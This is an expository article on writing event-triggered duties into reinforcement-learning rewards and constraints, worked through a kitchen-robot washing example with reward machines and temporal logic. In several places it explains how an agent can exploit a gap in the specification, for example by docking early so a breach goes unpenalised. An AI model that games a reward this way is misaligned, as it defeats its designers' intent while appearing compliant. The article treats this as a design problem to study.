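# Encoding Event-Triggered Duties in Reinforcement Learning Rewards and Constraints

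## Rewards, constraints and duties that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The designer writes the reward as a formula that gives a number for each step the agent takes. The designer must express everything they want from the agent in that formula or in separate constraints.

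Many of the duties people want robots to fulfil arise only after a particular event, called the trigger. For example, a robot must wash a cutting board after cutting raw chicken on it, but need not do so after cutting carrots, even if the board looks the same in both cases. Such duties are difficult to encode in reinforcement learning because its standard mathematics lets the reward depend only on the present situation.

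### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state) and a reward function. A textbook chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can collected. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run out, and then someone has to rescue the robot and the reward for that step is −3.

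The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. When γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history, but Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) point out in *About Time* that an agent with an ordinary MDP reward can do just as well by considering only the current state and choosing one fixed action there. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Many learning algorithms store estimates of these values in a table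 or a neural network and correct each estimate using the estimates for the states that follow.

Many tasks break up into episodes, such as single games of chess or single meals. An episode ends in a terminal state, which the textbook chapter treats as a state that leads only to itself and yields only zero reward, so its value is always zero. This simplifies the sums, but it also means that any penalty for breaching a duty must come by the time the episode ends.

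Constraints can also shape an agent's behaviour, alongside rewards. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a constrained MDP, or CMDP, as an MDP with an added cost function and a limit d. The cost function gives a non-negative number for each state and action, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep within the limit.

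### The Markov property

Under the Markov assumption, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on how the state is defined.

A rule with the same wording can require memory under one description of the state and not under another. A kitchen robot that can see the burner needs no memory to follow the rule "Turn off the burner if it is on". It does need memory to follow "Wash the board if it touched chicken", because a camera image of the board can't show whether it did. If the camera is moved so that the burner is out of view, the burner rule becomes a rule about the past, since the robot must recall whether it lit the flame. If the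 board is fitted with a sensor that detects contamination, the board rule no longer concerns the past. "Non-Markovian" is shorthand for "non-Markovian relative to this description of the state", and leaving out the second half tends to make the problem sound deeper than it is.

Work on such rewards goes back at least to 1996, when Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, considered a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone had asked for it, perhaps within the last k steps. They observed that it is usually easy to find a state space in which the robot's movements are Markovian, but harder to find one in which natural rewards are too. Similarly, in the kitchen example, chicken juice on the board changes what the robot ought to do but not how its next action will work. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in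 MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, added a robot that should close doors after opening them, and one that may enter a restricted area only after it has received permission. The permission case is useful because the earlier event need not leave any physical mark, whereas a laboratory test might detect chicken juice on the board.

If the designer ignores this dependence on the past and trains the robot only on what it can see, the robot can face reward conflicts. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, define a reward conflict as two steps that share the same state, action and next state but bring different rewards. Breakfastworld, one of their test environments, is similar to the kitchen example. The agent cooks, eats, washes up and leaves, and washing up brings a lower reward if the agent cooked twice than if it cooked once. An agent that sees only its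 present position cannot tell which reward to expect.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a penalty of p for leaving a contaminated board unwashed. Idling then incurs the penalty after a chicken meal but not after a vegetarian one. The kitchen looks the same to the robot in both cases, so its value table has only one entry for them. If half of its meals contain chicken, that entry ends up near −p/2, which is too mild after chicken and too harsh after a vegetarian meal, and it shifts whenever the robot changes its menu. Hyde and Santos point out more generally that the usual guarantee of convergence to an optimal policy holds only when transitions and rewards are both Markovian.

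A learner without memory can still look competent. Hyde and Santos compared several neural-network learners on errands in a small office grid, including one network that saw only its present position. This network did as well as the networks with memory at bringing coffee to the office, but only because the shortest path to the office happened to cross the coffee tile. It did badly when it had to patrol four rooms in a set order. So did a plain recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, while two recurrent networks with a mechanism for forgetting made slow progress. All the learners had more help than usual, because the researchers gave them a perfect run at every tenth attempt to compensate for rare rewards. If a robot is tested in a single room whose layout makes the right order of actions the shortest route, the test cannot distinguish a robot that keeps track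 of its duties from one that does not.

The old and simple remedy is to add the missing fact to the state. Brafman and colleagues describe extending the coffee robot's state with a record of whether someone has asked for coffee. A reward for bringing coffee in states with a request on record is then Markovian, and it rewards exactly the same behaviour as the original reward. The larger state space makes learning and planning slower, so most of the research since *Rewarding Behaviors* has tried to add as little as possible to the state. The same remedy works for costs, because the cost function of a CMDP also takes only the present state and action as its input.

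The robot's own actions determine whether the board has touched chicken, so a reliable record of those actions is enough to track contamination. The robot could instead treat contamination as a hidden fact about the world and estimate its probability, but that is unnecessary for this duty.

### Event labels and traces

A rule about past events needs names for the events. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from a set P of propositions, each of which stands for a high-level event that the agent can detect. A labelling function L then takes a step (the state s, the action a and the next state s′) and returns the set of propositions that are true at that step:

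L : S × A × S → 2^P

Here 2^P is the set of all subsets of P, so a step may have several labels, one, or none. An MDP together with a labelling function is called a labelled MDP. Definitions of the labelling function differ slightly. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, who train agents to comply with social and legal norms in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, label the state and the action but leave out the next state. The difference has no effect in the kitchen example, because every event that matters there is something the robot does.

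The trace of an episode is its sequence of labels. If the robot cuts chicken, serves the meal, washes the board and docks, the trace is *chicken, serve, wash, dock*. The trace omits where the robot stood and which knife it held, because the designer keeps only the events that some rule mentions.

This depends heavily on accurate labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) states that traces must represent the history faithfully if an agent is to find a good policy from them. If the detector misses the moment the knife touches the chicken, the trace contains no trigger, and no reward or cost formula can restore the duty. The kitchen example assumes that the labels are always right, which makes every encoding look better than it would with a detector that makes mistakes.

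The number of possible traces also grows exponentially with their length. Once the meal is out, each further step in the kitchen can carry the label *chicken*, the label *wash* or no label, so ten more steps allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 continuations. A policy with a separate instruction for each would be impractical to learn, but tracking the duty only requires knowing whether a wash is still due and how many steps remain. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the labels and keeps this kind of summary in its state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that rewards that are non-Markovian in the environment's state become Markovian once the automaton's state is added to it.

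### The kitchen example

A kitchen robot prepares one meal per episode. It can cut chicken or vegetables, serve the meal, wash the board, wait, or go to its dock, and each action takes one step. The reward is 10 for serving a chicken meal, 6 for serving a vegetarian meal, and −2 for washing the board. The first cut, waiting and docking have a reward of 0. Handling chicken again has a reward of −1 and means the board needs washing again. Docking ends the episode, and the robot may dock at any time, including right after serving. Returns are undiscounted sums of rewards unless a discount factor is shown.

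Cutting chicken triggers a duty to wash the board within three steps. If the robot cuts chicken at step 1, the duty is pending until the robot washes the board or step 4 passes. Washing at step 2, 3 or 4 discharges the duty, meaning that it fulfils and ends it. If step 4 passes without a wash, the robot is in breach.

The robot can see which stage the meal has reached (nothing prepared, chicken cut, vegetables cut or meal served) but not whether the board is contaminated. Once the plate has left, the kitchen looks the same regardless of which meal was on it.

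The comparison covers four behaviours. The task reward in the last column counts only the meal and the washing, with no bonus or penalty for the duty itself. A dash marks a step without a label, such as cutting vegetables, which no duty depends on.

| Behaviour | Trace | What becomes of the duty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook chicken, wash and dock | chicken, serve, wash, dock | discharge at step 3 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
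| Cook chicken and let the deadline pass | chicken, serve, –, –, dock | breach after step 4 | 10 |
| Cook chicken and dock at once | chicken, serve, dock | still pending when the episode ends | 10 |
| Cook vegetarian | –, serve, dock | no duty arises | 6 |

The task reward alone gives the robot no reason to wash. The two behaviours that leave the board dirty share the highest score, 10, while the behaviour the designer wants scores 8 and the vegetarian meal scores 6. If a correction lowers the score for cooking chicken by more than 2 points even when the robot always washes, the robot will never cook chicken.

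The designer cannot fix this with a reward on the visible state either. After serving the meal, the robot sees an empty counter, and washing the board leaves that view unchanged. Let w be the net reward for a wash there, after the penalty of 2. If w is positive, the robot gains as much from each further wash, so it never stops. If w is negative, it does better not to wash at all. If w is zero, washing once is as good as not washing, so the reward does not favour a clean board. A penalty for docking does not help, because it is the same before and after the wash. Washing before serving has the same problem, because the view of the cut chicken does not change either. Random choice does not solve the problem. A robot that tosses a coin between washing and docking washes once per episode on average, but it docks without having washed in half of all episodes.

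The state therefore has to include the pending duty in some form. This makes it possible to reward or penalise the robot for the right thing, but it does not determine how large the rewards and penalties should be or when to give them. The remaining problem is to find rewards or constraints that make the first behaviour, to cook chicken, wash and dock, optimal.

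## What an event-triggered duty consists of

Before assigning a number to the washing duty, the designer has to decide exactly when it begins, what ends it and when the robot has failed. Everyday wording leaves much of this open. "Wash the board after cutting chicken" gives no deadline and leaves unclear what the robot must do if someone throws the board away.

### The parts of a duty

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, write each norm as a list of five items: whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, the action that triggers it, the action it requires or forbids, a deadline, and a penalty for breach. They count the deadline from when the triggering action ends. Under one of their norms, a program that plans disaster relief must stop the water distribution within 2 time units of detecting poison in the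 water or lose 10 units of utility. The kitchen example specifies the first four items for the washing duty, whose content (the required action) is to wash the board, but not the penalty.

A duty stays in force by default. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes temporal logics in which an obligation carries over from one state to the next until the agent discharges or breaches it.

A duty can also end by cancellation, without discharge or breach. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a customer who owes payment for a wedding cake. If the baker fails to deliver the cake before the wedding, the customer may no longer have to pay. In the kitchen example, a cook might throw away the contaminated board at step 2, leaving the robot nothing to wash.

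Some duties continue after their deadline. Governatori and colleagues point out that a customer still has to pay a late bill, but a baker no longer has to deliver a wedding cake once the party is over. The kitchen duty, like the baker's, ends when it is breached. If the designer still wants the robot to wash the board late, they can add a new duty that the breach triggers.

When the same event happens twice in an episode, Shams and colleagues create a separate instance of the norm each time, with its own deadline. If the robot handles chicken at step 1, washes at step 2 and handles chicken again at step 3, the new duty runs until step 6. If it handles chicken at steps 1 and 2 and washes at step 3, that one wash discharges both duties. If it never washes, it breaches two duties by leaving one board dirty, and the designer has to decide whether to penalize it once or twice.

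### Kinds of duty

Duties also differ in how long their content must hold. Governatori and colleagues distinguish achievement obligations, which require something to happen at least once before the deadline, from maintenance obligations, which require something to hold at every moment until the deadline. Paying an invoice within 30 days is an achievement obligation, and keeping a bank balance positive for 30 days after opening the account is a maintenance obligation. If the invoice is still unpaid when the 30 days end, the duty to pay it is breached. The duty to keep the balance positive ends at that point, so any breach of it must have happened earlier.

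Washing the board is an achievement obligation. A maintenance obligation with the same trigger would be to keep the salad covered from when the robot cuts chicken until it washes the board.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) also uses punctual obligations, which require something at the moment of the trigger. An example is "Wear gloves whenever you handle raw chicken." When the robot handles raw chicken, it either has gloves on at that step or is in breach, so a punctual obligation is never pending.

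A prohibition requires the agent not to do something. Governatori and colleagues say prohibitions make up a large class of maintenance obligations, because avoiding a bad state means making sure it never holds while the obligation is in force. An example is "Do not cut salad on the board between using it for chicken and washing it." In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) simulate agents that infer norms by watching one another. They write "Don't empty the apple orchard" as a prohibition and "Pay the cleaner in the next 30 steps" as an obligation, but add that the distinction is not fundamental, since negating the effect turns one form into the other.

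An agent cannot breach a permission, but a permission can make an exception to a duty. Suppose the robot may handle chicken without gloves if it uses tongs. Neufeld and colleagues would apply a penalty of r for handling chicken without gloves and add r back if the robot was using tongs, so that the two amounts cancel. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe writing the exception into the trigger instead, so that the robot needs gloves only when it handles chicken without tongs. They concede that listing every exception in advance might be tedious.

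A contrary-to-duty obligation takes effect because the agent has breached another duty. Roderick Chisholm drew logicians' attention to such obligations in 1963. For example, a kitchen robot might have to put the board in disinfectant if it has missed the washing deadline.

The usual template for a contrary-to-duty obligation has two clauses, "α is obligatory" and "if not α, then β is obligatory". Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, objects that the second clause does not mention a breach. Under that template, a firm that collected personal data would have to destroy them even if it had the right to collect them. The clause "if nobody has washed the board, disinfect it" has the same fault, because it applies even after a vegetarian meal, when no duty to wash the board was breached. Governatori therefore defines compensatory obligations, whose trigger is the breach itself.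 An agent that fulfils one is still in a legal situation, though a worse one than if it had fulfilled the original duty.

### Formulas for compliance and breach

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its formulas describe infinite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the same formulas on finite sequences, and this version, LTLf, suits episodes that end. Its operators have the following meanings at a given step of a trace:

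- *next φ*: there is a next step, and φ is true there.
- *eventually φ*: φ is true now or at some later step.
- *always φ*: φ is true now and at every later step.
- *φ until ψ*: ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- *φ releases ψ*: ψ is true up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or to the end of the trace if φ never becomes true.

The difference between *until* and *releases* matters for duties because "φ until ψ" is false if ψ never holds, even when φ holds throughout, whereas "φ releases ψ" can be true even if φ never holds.

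With trigger β, content α and deadline δ, Neufeld and colleagues use these formulas:

| Obligation | Compliance | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | always (β implies α) | eventually (β and not α) |
| Maintenance | always (β implies (δ releases α)) | eventually (β and (not δ until not α)) |
| Achievement | always (β implies (α releases not δ)) | eventually (β and (not α until δ)) |

Each breach formula is the negation of the compliance formula beside it. For the covered salad, the maintenance breach formula means the robot cuts chicken at some step and then uncovers the salad before washing the board. For the washing duty, the achievement breach formula means the robot cuts chicken and the deadline arrives before it washes the board.

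The achievement formula treats the deadline as an event, so the trace needs a label for it. Suppose a timer starts when the robot cuts chicken, and δ is the label *ring*. Under this formula, a wash on the same step as the ring is too late, because "not wash" only has to hold before the ring. The kitchen rule accepts a wash at step 4, so the timer must ring at step 5. *Governing Governance* describes a convention that still counts a duty as fulfilled if it is met at the same moment as the deadline. Under that convention, the timer would ring at step 4.

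A single deadline label can produce a false breach when the robot triggers the duty more than once. If the robot cuts chicken at step 1, washes at step 2 and handles chicken again at step 3, the timer from step 1 may still expire at step 5, making the breach formula true even though the robot has until step 6 to wash. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) acknowledges a similar limit in its logic, which cannot have two obligations with different deadlines in force at the same time.

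The designer can avoid both the timer and this problem by counting steps inside the formula:

eventually (chicken and next (not wash and next (not wash and next (not wash))))

This is true exactly when three steps follow a cut and none of them is a wash, which matches the kitchen rule.

The breach formula must also change slightly to allow for cancellation. If κ is the label for throwing the board away, the formula becomes "eventually (β and ((not α and not κ) until δ))". An agent is in breach if it has neither washed the board nor thrown it away by the deadline.

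A formula that starts with "eventually" also stays true once it becomes true, so it has the same value after one breach as after five. Neufeld and colleagues convert each formula into a finite automaton and reset it after each breach. For punctual and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state just before the breach, so the agent receives another penalty for every further step on which the salad is uncovered.

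### Traces that stop before the deadline

The robot that cooks chicken and docks at once produces the trace *chicken, serve, dock*. Only step 1 has the label *chicken*, so the breach formula, "eventually (chicken and (not wash until ring))", can be true only if "not wash until ring" is true at step 1. The robot never washes, but "until" also requires the timer to ring, and the episode ends before the timer would ring at step 5. The breach formula is therefore false. The compliance formula is its negation, so it is true and the trace counts as compliant.

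The formula "always (chicken implies eventually wash)", which has no deadline, has the opposite truth value on the same trace. At step 1, "chicken" is true but "eventually wash" is false, because no wash occurs in any of the three steps. The implication is therefore false at step 1, which makes the whole formula false.

The table applies both formulas to the four behaviours from the kitchen example and to a robot that washes one step too late.

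| Trace | eventually (chicken and (not wash until ring)) | always (chicken implies eventually wash) |
|---|---|---|
| chicken, serve, wash, dock | false: no breach | true: satisfied |
| chicken, serve, –, –, dock (ring at step 5) | true: breach | false: failure |
| chicken, serve, dock | false: no breach | false: failure |
| –, serve, dock | false: no breach | true: satisfied |
| chicken, serve, –, –, wash, dock (ring at step 5) | true: breach | true: satisfied |

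The step-counting formula gives the same verdict as the timer formula on all five traces. It is false on *chicken, serve, dock* because the third "next" has no step to refer to. The verdict on the unfinished trace therefore doesn't depend on the timer.

The designer cannot simply switch to the formula without a deadline, because it accepts the late wash. It is also false whenever a duty is pending, even if the robot still has plenty of time. For example, it is false after the first two steps of the well-behaved episode, when the trace is *chicken, serve*. Its truth value is therefore meaningful only once the episode is over.

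Logicians have dealt with unfinished traces in several ways. Shams and colleagues assume that every deadline falls before the plan ends, so no norm can be pending at the end. They mention that one could instead count all pending norms as complied with, or all as violated. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* defines an obligation as existing only if its deadline eventually arrives. Under this definition, if the kitchen robot docks before the timer rings, it never had a duty to wash.

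If the endless repetitions of a terminal state count as steps, then step 4 does pass without a wash and the step-counting formula is true, but the penalty comes too late to reach the agent. Logic alone does not determine which of these conventions is right, so the designer has to choose one. A learning agent can exploit a choice that lets it dock early without penalty.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort requirements in a related way, by whether a failure can be detected while the program is still running. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) informally describe a safety property as a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens during execution, and a liveness property as a requirement that some good thing eventually happens.

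The formal definitions concern infinite traces. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls a set L of infinite traces a safety property if every trace σ outside L has a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

for every σ ∉ L there is a k such that, for every infinite trace ρ, σ[1..k] · ρ ∉ L

Here σ[1..k] is the first k steps of σ, and the dot joins it to ρ. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, because every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property.

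The washing duty with its deadline is a safety property. Once the trace has begun *chicken, serve, –, –*, the robot has missed the deadline and no later wash can change that. Without the deadline, the duty would be a liveness property, because the robot could still wash the board on the next step, however long it had left it dirty. The designer would then have no particular step at which to penalize the robot for a breach.

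An obligation to do something by a deadline is a safety property, as a prohibition is, because the bad thing that must never happen is the deadline passing with the duty unperformed. Alpern and Schneider also show that any property of execution traces combines a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Keep the salad covered until you wash the board", with the standard LTL meaning of "until", combines a ban on uncovering the salad before the wash with a duty to wash the board at some point, with no deadline.

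Episodes complicate this scheme because they end. Once the robot docks, the episode is over and it can no longer wash the board, so the duty without a deadline fails on *chicken, serve, dock*. The same trace has no bad prefix for the duty with a deadline, because it ends one step too soon to contain one.

### Whether a formula can state a duty

All these formulas describe what happened, and Governatori doubts that this is enough to represent norms. An agent can violate an obligation without contradiction, and the result may still be legally acceptable if the agent makes amends. He tests temporal logic on an invented privacy act with three rules. The first forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second excuses illegal collection if the collector destroys the personal information before looking at it. The third forbids collecting medical information unless the collector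 is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Governatori described this case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal. In his LTL translation, however, the organisation complies. He translates "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens", so the link between the two bans becomes "if the organisation never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The organisation did collect personal information, so this conditional is trivially true and the medical collection does not violate it.

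In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply that the translation is at fault, because permitting something does not mean predicting that it will happen. They instead write formulas for the conduct itself. A trace is in violation if, at some step without a court order, the organisation collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys afterwards. The organisation in the example fails this test immediately. Governatori had already conceded that his paradox defeats only one formalisation, but he considers such formulas useless, because people must first work out which conduct is illegal and the logic only records their answer.

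Neufeld and colleagues accept part of each position. They prove that no LTL formula can state an obligation if the formula must also be true on exactly the traces that comply. Suppose such a formula O stated that washing is obligatory after chicken. Its negation would state that washing is not obligatory, which is a permission. Every trace complies with a permission, so the negation would have to be true on every trace. On a trace where the robot washes, O and its negation would both be true, which is impossible. They therefore use the formula only to pick out the traces that comply, not to state the duty.

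A sanction can then supply what the formula lacks. In 1958 the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson proposed reducing statements about obligation to statements about necessity, so that "α is obligatory" becomes "necessarily, if not α, then there is a sanction". Neufeld and colleagues follow this model in their reinforcement learning agents, where the breach formula describes the failure and a negative reward serves as the sanction.

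Giving each duty its own breach formula and penalty also makes contrary-to-duty obligations workable. If the designer joins "wash in time" and "if you didn't, disinfect the board" into one compliance formula, missing the deadline makes the whole formula false, so the robot then gains nothing by disinfecting the board. With separate penalties, it still has a reason to disinfect.

Governatori's complaint about human labour matters little for a kitchen with one duty, where the formula fits on one line. It matters more for a legal code with many interacting rules. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers an algorithm that derives the formulas from a set of norms, but the algorithm has to check every combination of labels, over a million for 20 labels, and it has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. For the washing duty, the weak point of the sanction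 approach is the breach formula, which is false on *chicken, serve, dock*. A robot that docks at once therefore incurs no penalty, however large the designer makes it.

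## Reward machines: remembering that a duty is pending

A breach formula classifies a trace, but a learning agent must choose its next action while the trace is still growing. To wash the board in time, the kitchen robot needs information at each step about whether a wash is due and how many steps remain. A reward machine records both in its state, and the rewards it gives depend on that state as well as on what the robot does.

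### Why the visible state is not enough

Whether the robot cuts and serves chicken or vegetables, it ends in the same visible state, *meal served*, but it owes a wash only if it cut chicken.

A reward that depends only on visible states and actions cannot encode this duty. The designer needs washing in the *meal served* state to earn a positive net reward after chicken and a negative one after vegetables, but the net reward would be the same in both cases.

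This holds even for a robot that remembers what it cut, because washing earns it no more after chicken than after vegetables.

The robot's memory is a separate problem. A memoryless policy assigns each visible state an action, or fixed probabilities for several actions, so it must behave the same way after both histories even if the reward differs between them. Suppose the robot washes in *meal served* with probability q and otherwise docks. It then washes the board after a fraction q of its chicken meals, so reaching 95% requires q = 0.95. At that value it averages 19 washes per episode, whether the meal is chicken or vegetarian. At 2 points a wash, it loses an average of 38 points per episode, while the meal earns 10 or 6.

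The pending duty therefore has to enter both the reward and the information on which the policy acts.

### Rewards that depend on the history

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove made the reward a function of the whole history in 1996. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, restate their definition. A non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP, has the states S, actions A and transition probabilities Tr of an ordinary MDP, but its reward function takes a sequence as its input:

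R̄ : (S × A)* → ℝ

Here (S × A)* is the set of all finite sequences of state-action pairs. The agent receives a reward after each step, and the value of a history π is the discounted sum

v(π) = Σᵢ γⁱ⁻¹ R̄(the first i steps of π)

A policy for an NMRDP may also depend on the history. The transitions remain Markovian, so only the reward needs a memory.

Listing R̄ history by history would be hopeless even in the kitchen. De Giacomo and colleagues instead specify it with pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each made up of an LTLf formula and a number. The agent receives rᵢ at every step at which the history so far satisfies φᵢ. (A "restraining bolt" is a set of such pairs that an outside authority attaches to an agent.)

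Taken literally, this scheme penalizes the kitchen robot too often, because the breach formula stays true after the breach. If the reward for that formula is −p, the robot receives −p at step 4 and again at step 5 of the trace *chicken, serve, –, –, dock*. A robot that stayed longer would be penalized at every further step, so it would have a reason to hurry to the dock. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, avoid the repeated penalty by resetting the formula's automaton after each breach. The kitchen machine below includes such a reset.

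### The definition of a reward machine

A reward machine represents a history-dependent reward with finitely many states. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, give the definition of Toro Icarte and colleagues as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U gives the next machine state for each machine state and label.
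- δᵣ : U × U → [S × A × S → ℝ] gives a reward function for each pair of machine states. That function then assigns a number to the environment's step.

Simpler versions return a number directly. In the version that *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) describes, the number depends on the machine state and the label. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), it depends on the machine states before and after the step. The kitchen machine needs the version with labels because it can move from "one step left" to "no duty pending" either when the robot washes in time or when the deadline passes, and the designer wants different rewards for the two. With a number for each pair of machine states, the designer would have to add a separate state for breach.

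### A machine for the washing duty

The kitchen machine has four states. In u₀ no duty is pending, and in u₃, u₂ and u₁ the robot has three, two and one steps left in which to wash, respectively. Let b be a bonus for fulfilling the duty and p a penalty for breaching it, either of which may be zero. The robot also receives its usual task reward at each step.

| Machine state | Label | Next state | Duty reward |
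|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no duty pending) | chicken | u₃ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₃ (three steps left) | wash | u₀ | b |
| u₃ | anything else | u₂ | 0 |
| u₂ (two steps left) | wash | u₀ | b |
| u₂ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ (one step left) | wash | u₀ | b |
| u₁ | chicken | u₃ | −p |
| u₁ | anything else | u₀ | −p |

Handling chicken again in u₃ or u₂ does not restart the countdown, because the earlier duty's deadline still applies. Handling chicken in u₁ breaches the old duty and triggers a new one on the same step, so the machine applies the penalty p and moves to u₃. The reset that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use would miss this new duty, because it returns the automaton to its initial state without reading the label again.

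The four behaviours take the machine through these states:

| Behaviour | Machine states | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cook chicken, wash and dock | u₀, u₃, u₂, u₀, u₀ | 8 + b |
| Cook chicken and let the deadline pass | u₀, u₃, u₂, u₁, u₀, u₀ | 10 − p |
| Cook chicken and dock at once | u₀, u₃, u₂, u₁ | 10 |
| Cook vegetarian | u₀, u₀, u₀, u₀ | 6 |

If the robot docks right after serving, the episode ends with the reward machine in state u₁. This state records that a wash is due, but no row of the first table penalizes ending there.

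### The product of kitchen and machine

To use the machine for learning, the designer combines it with the environment into a product MDP, whose states pair a visible state with a machine state. The kitchen has four visible stages before the robot docks and the machine has four states, so the product MDP has 16 pairs plus a terminal state. Some pairs never occur. For example, a wash cannot be due before anything has been prepared.

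When the robot serves the chicken from the pair (*chicken cut*, u₃), the environment moves to *meal served* and gives a reward of 10. The labelling function returns *serve*, so the machine moves from u₃ to u₂ and adds no reward, making the new pair (*meal served*, u₂). If the robot now washes, the visible state stays the same, but the pair becomes (*meal served*, u₀) and the reward is −2 + b. The policy can wash in one of these pairs and dock in the other, which no memoryless policy on the visible state alone could do.

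In general, the transition probabilities and rewards of the product are:

Tr′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = Tr(s, a, s′) if δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)) = u′, and 0 otherwise

R′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = R(s, a, s′) + δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The reward and the next pair of environment and machine states depend only on the current pair and the action, so the product is an ordinary MDP. Nobody has to write it out in full, because during training the program feeds each label to the machine and gives the learner the current pair.

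De Giacomo and colleagues credit the theorem that justifies this step to Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018). It covers any NMRDP whose rewards come from a finite set of LTLf formulas, each paired with a number. If the product is built with one automaton per formula, the resulting MDP is equivalent to the NMRDP as Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove define equivalence. Under their definition, each NMRDP state has its own counterpart in the MDP, corresponding states have the same transition probabilities, and corresponding histories bring the same rewards.

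A related lemma shows that every policy for the product has a counterpart for the NMRDP that earns the same rewards, and vice versa. To find the counterpart's action after a given history, one runs the automata over that history and looks up the product policy's action for the resulting pair. An optimal policy for the product is therefore also optimal for the NMRDP, and standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, can find it.

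The equivalence holds only if the environment's transitions are already Markovian in the visible state, because the automaton supplies memory only for the reward. The kitchen meets this condition, since a dirty board does not change how the robot's next action works. The automata must also be finite and deterministic, have a next state for every label, and reset at the start of each episode. The labels must match what happened.

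### The policy has to see the machine's state

The lemma compares policies that act on the pair, so the robot's input must include the machine's state. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore give their agents extra features that show how far each formula has progressed. They note that without these features, an agent could not act differently at different stages.

This is easy to overlook in practice. If the machine computes rewards in the background and the robot receives only the camera image, the robot is again limited to memoryless policies and can't wash once and then dock, even though the program runs without an error and every reward is correct. The reverse mistake is to show the robot the machine's state but give it only the task reward. The robot can then tell when a wash is due, but it still scores 10 by docking at once and 8 by washing first.

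A recurrent network could in principle work out the machine's state from the labels, but experiments suggest that agents learn much more easily when given the state directly. Parac and colleagues trained agents in a small grid to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Agents that received the state of a hand-written reward machine learned the task. A recurrent network that received the event labels never learned it consistently, even when the labels were perfect. In a second environment, where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls in a certain order, the recurrent network learned two of the tasks more slowly than the machine-based agents and made no progress on the task with the longest sequence.

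The machine can also speed up learning. *Numeric Reward Machines* summarises three methods by Toro Icarte and colleagues. The simplest is ordinary Q-learning on the product. The second adds counterfactual experiences. Suppose the robot washes in *meal served* while the machine is in u₂. The robot's view and the effect of washing would be the same in any other machine state, and the machine's table gives the next state and the reward for each. One real wash therefore lets the learner update its estimates for all four machine states, including u₀, where a wash loses 2 points and achieves nothing. The third method is hierarchical. It trains a low-level policy for each move between machine states, such as from u₂ to u₀, and a high-level policy that chooses which move to attempt next.

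### How many states overlapping duties need

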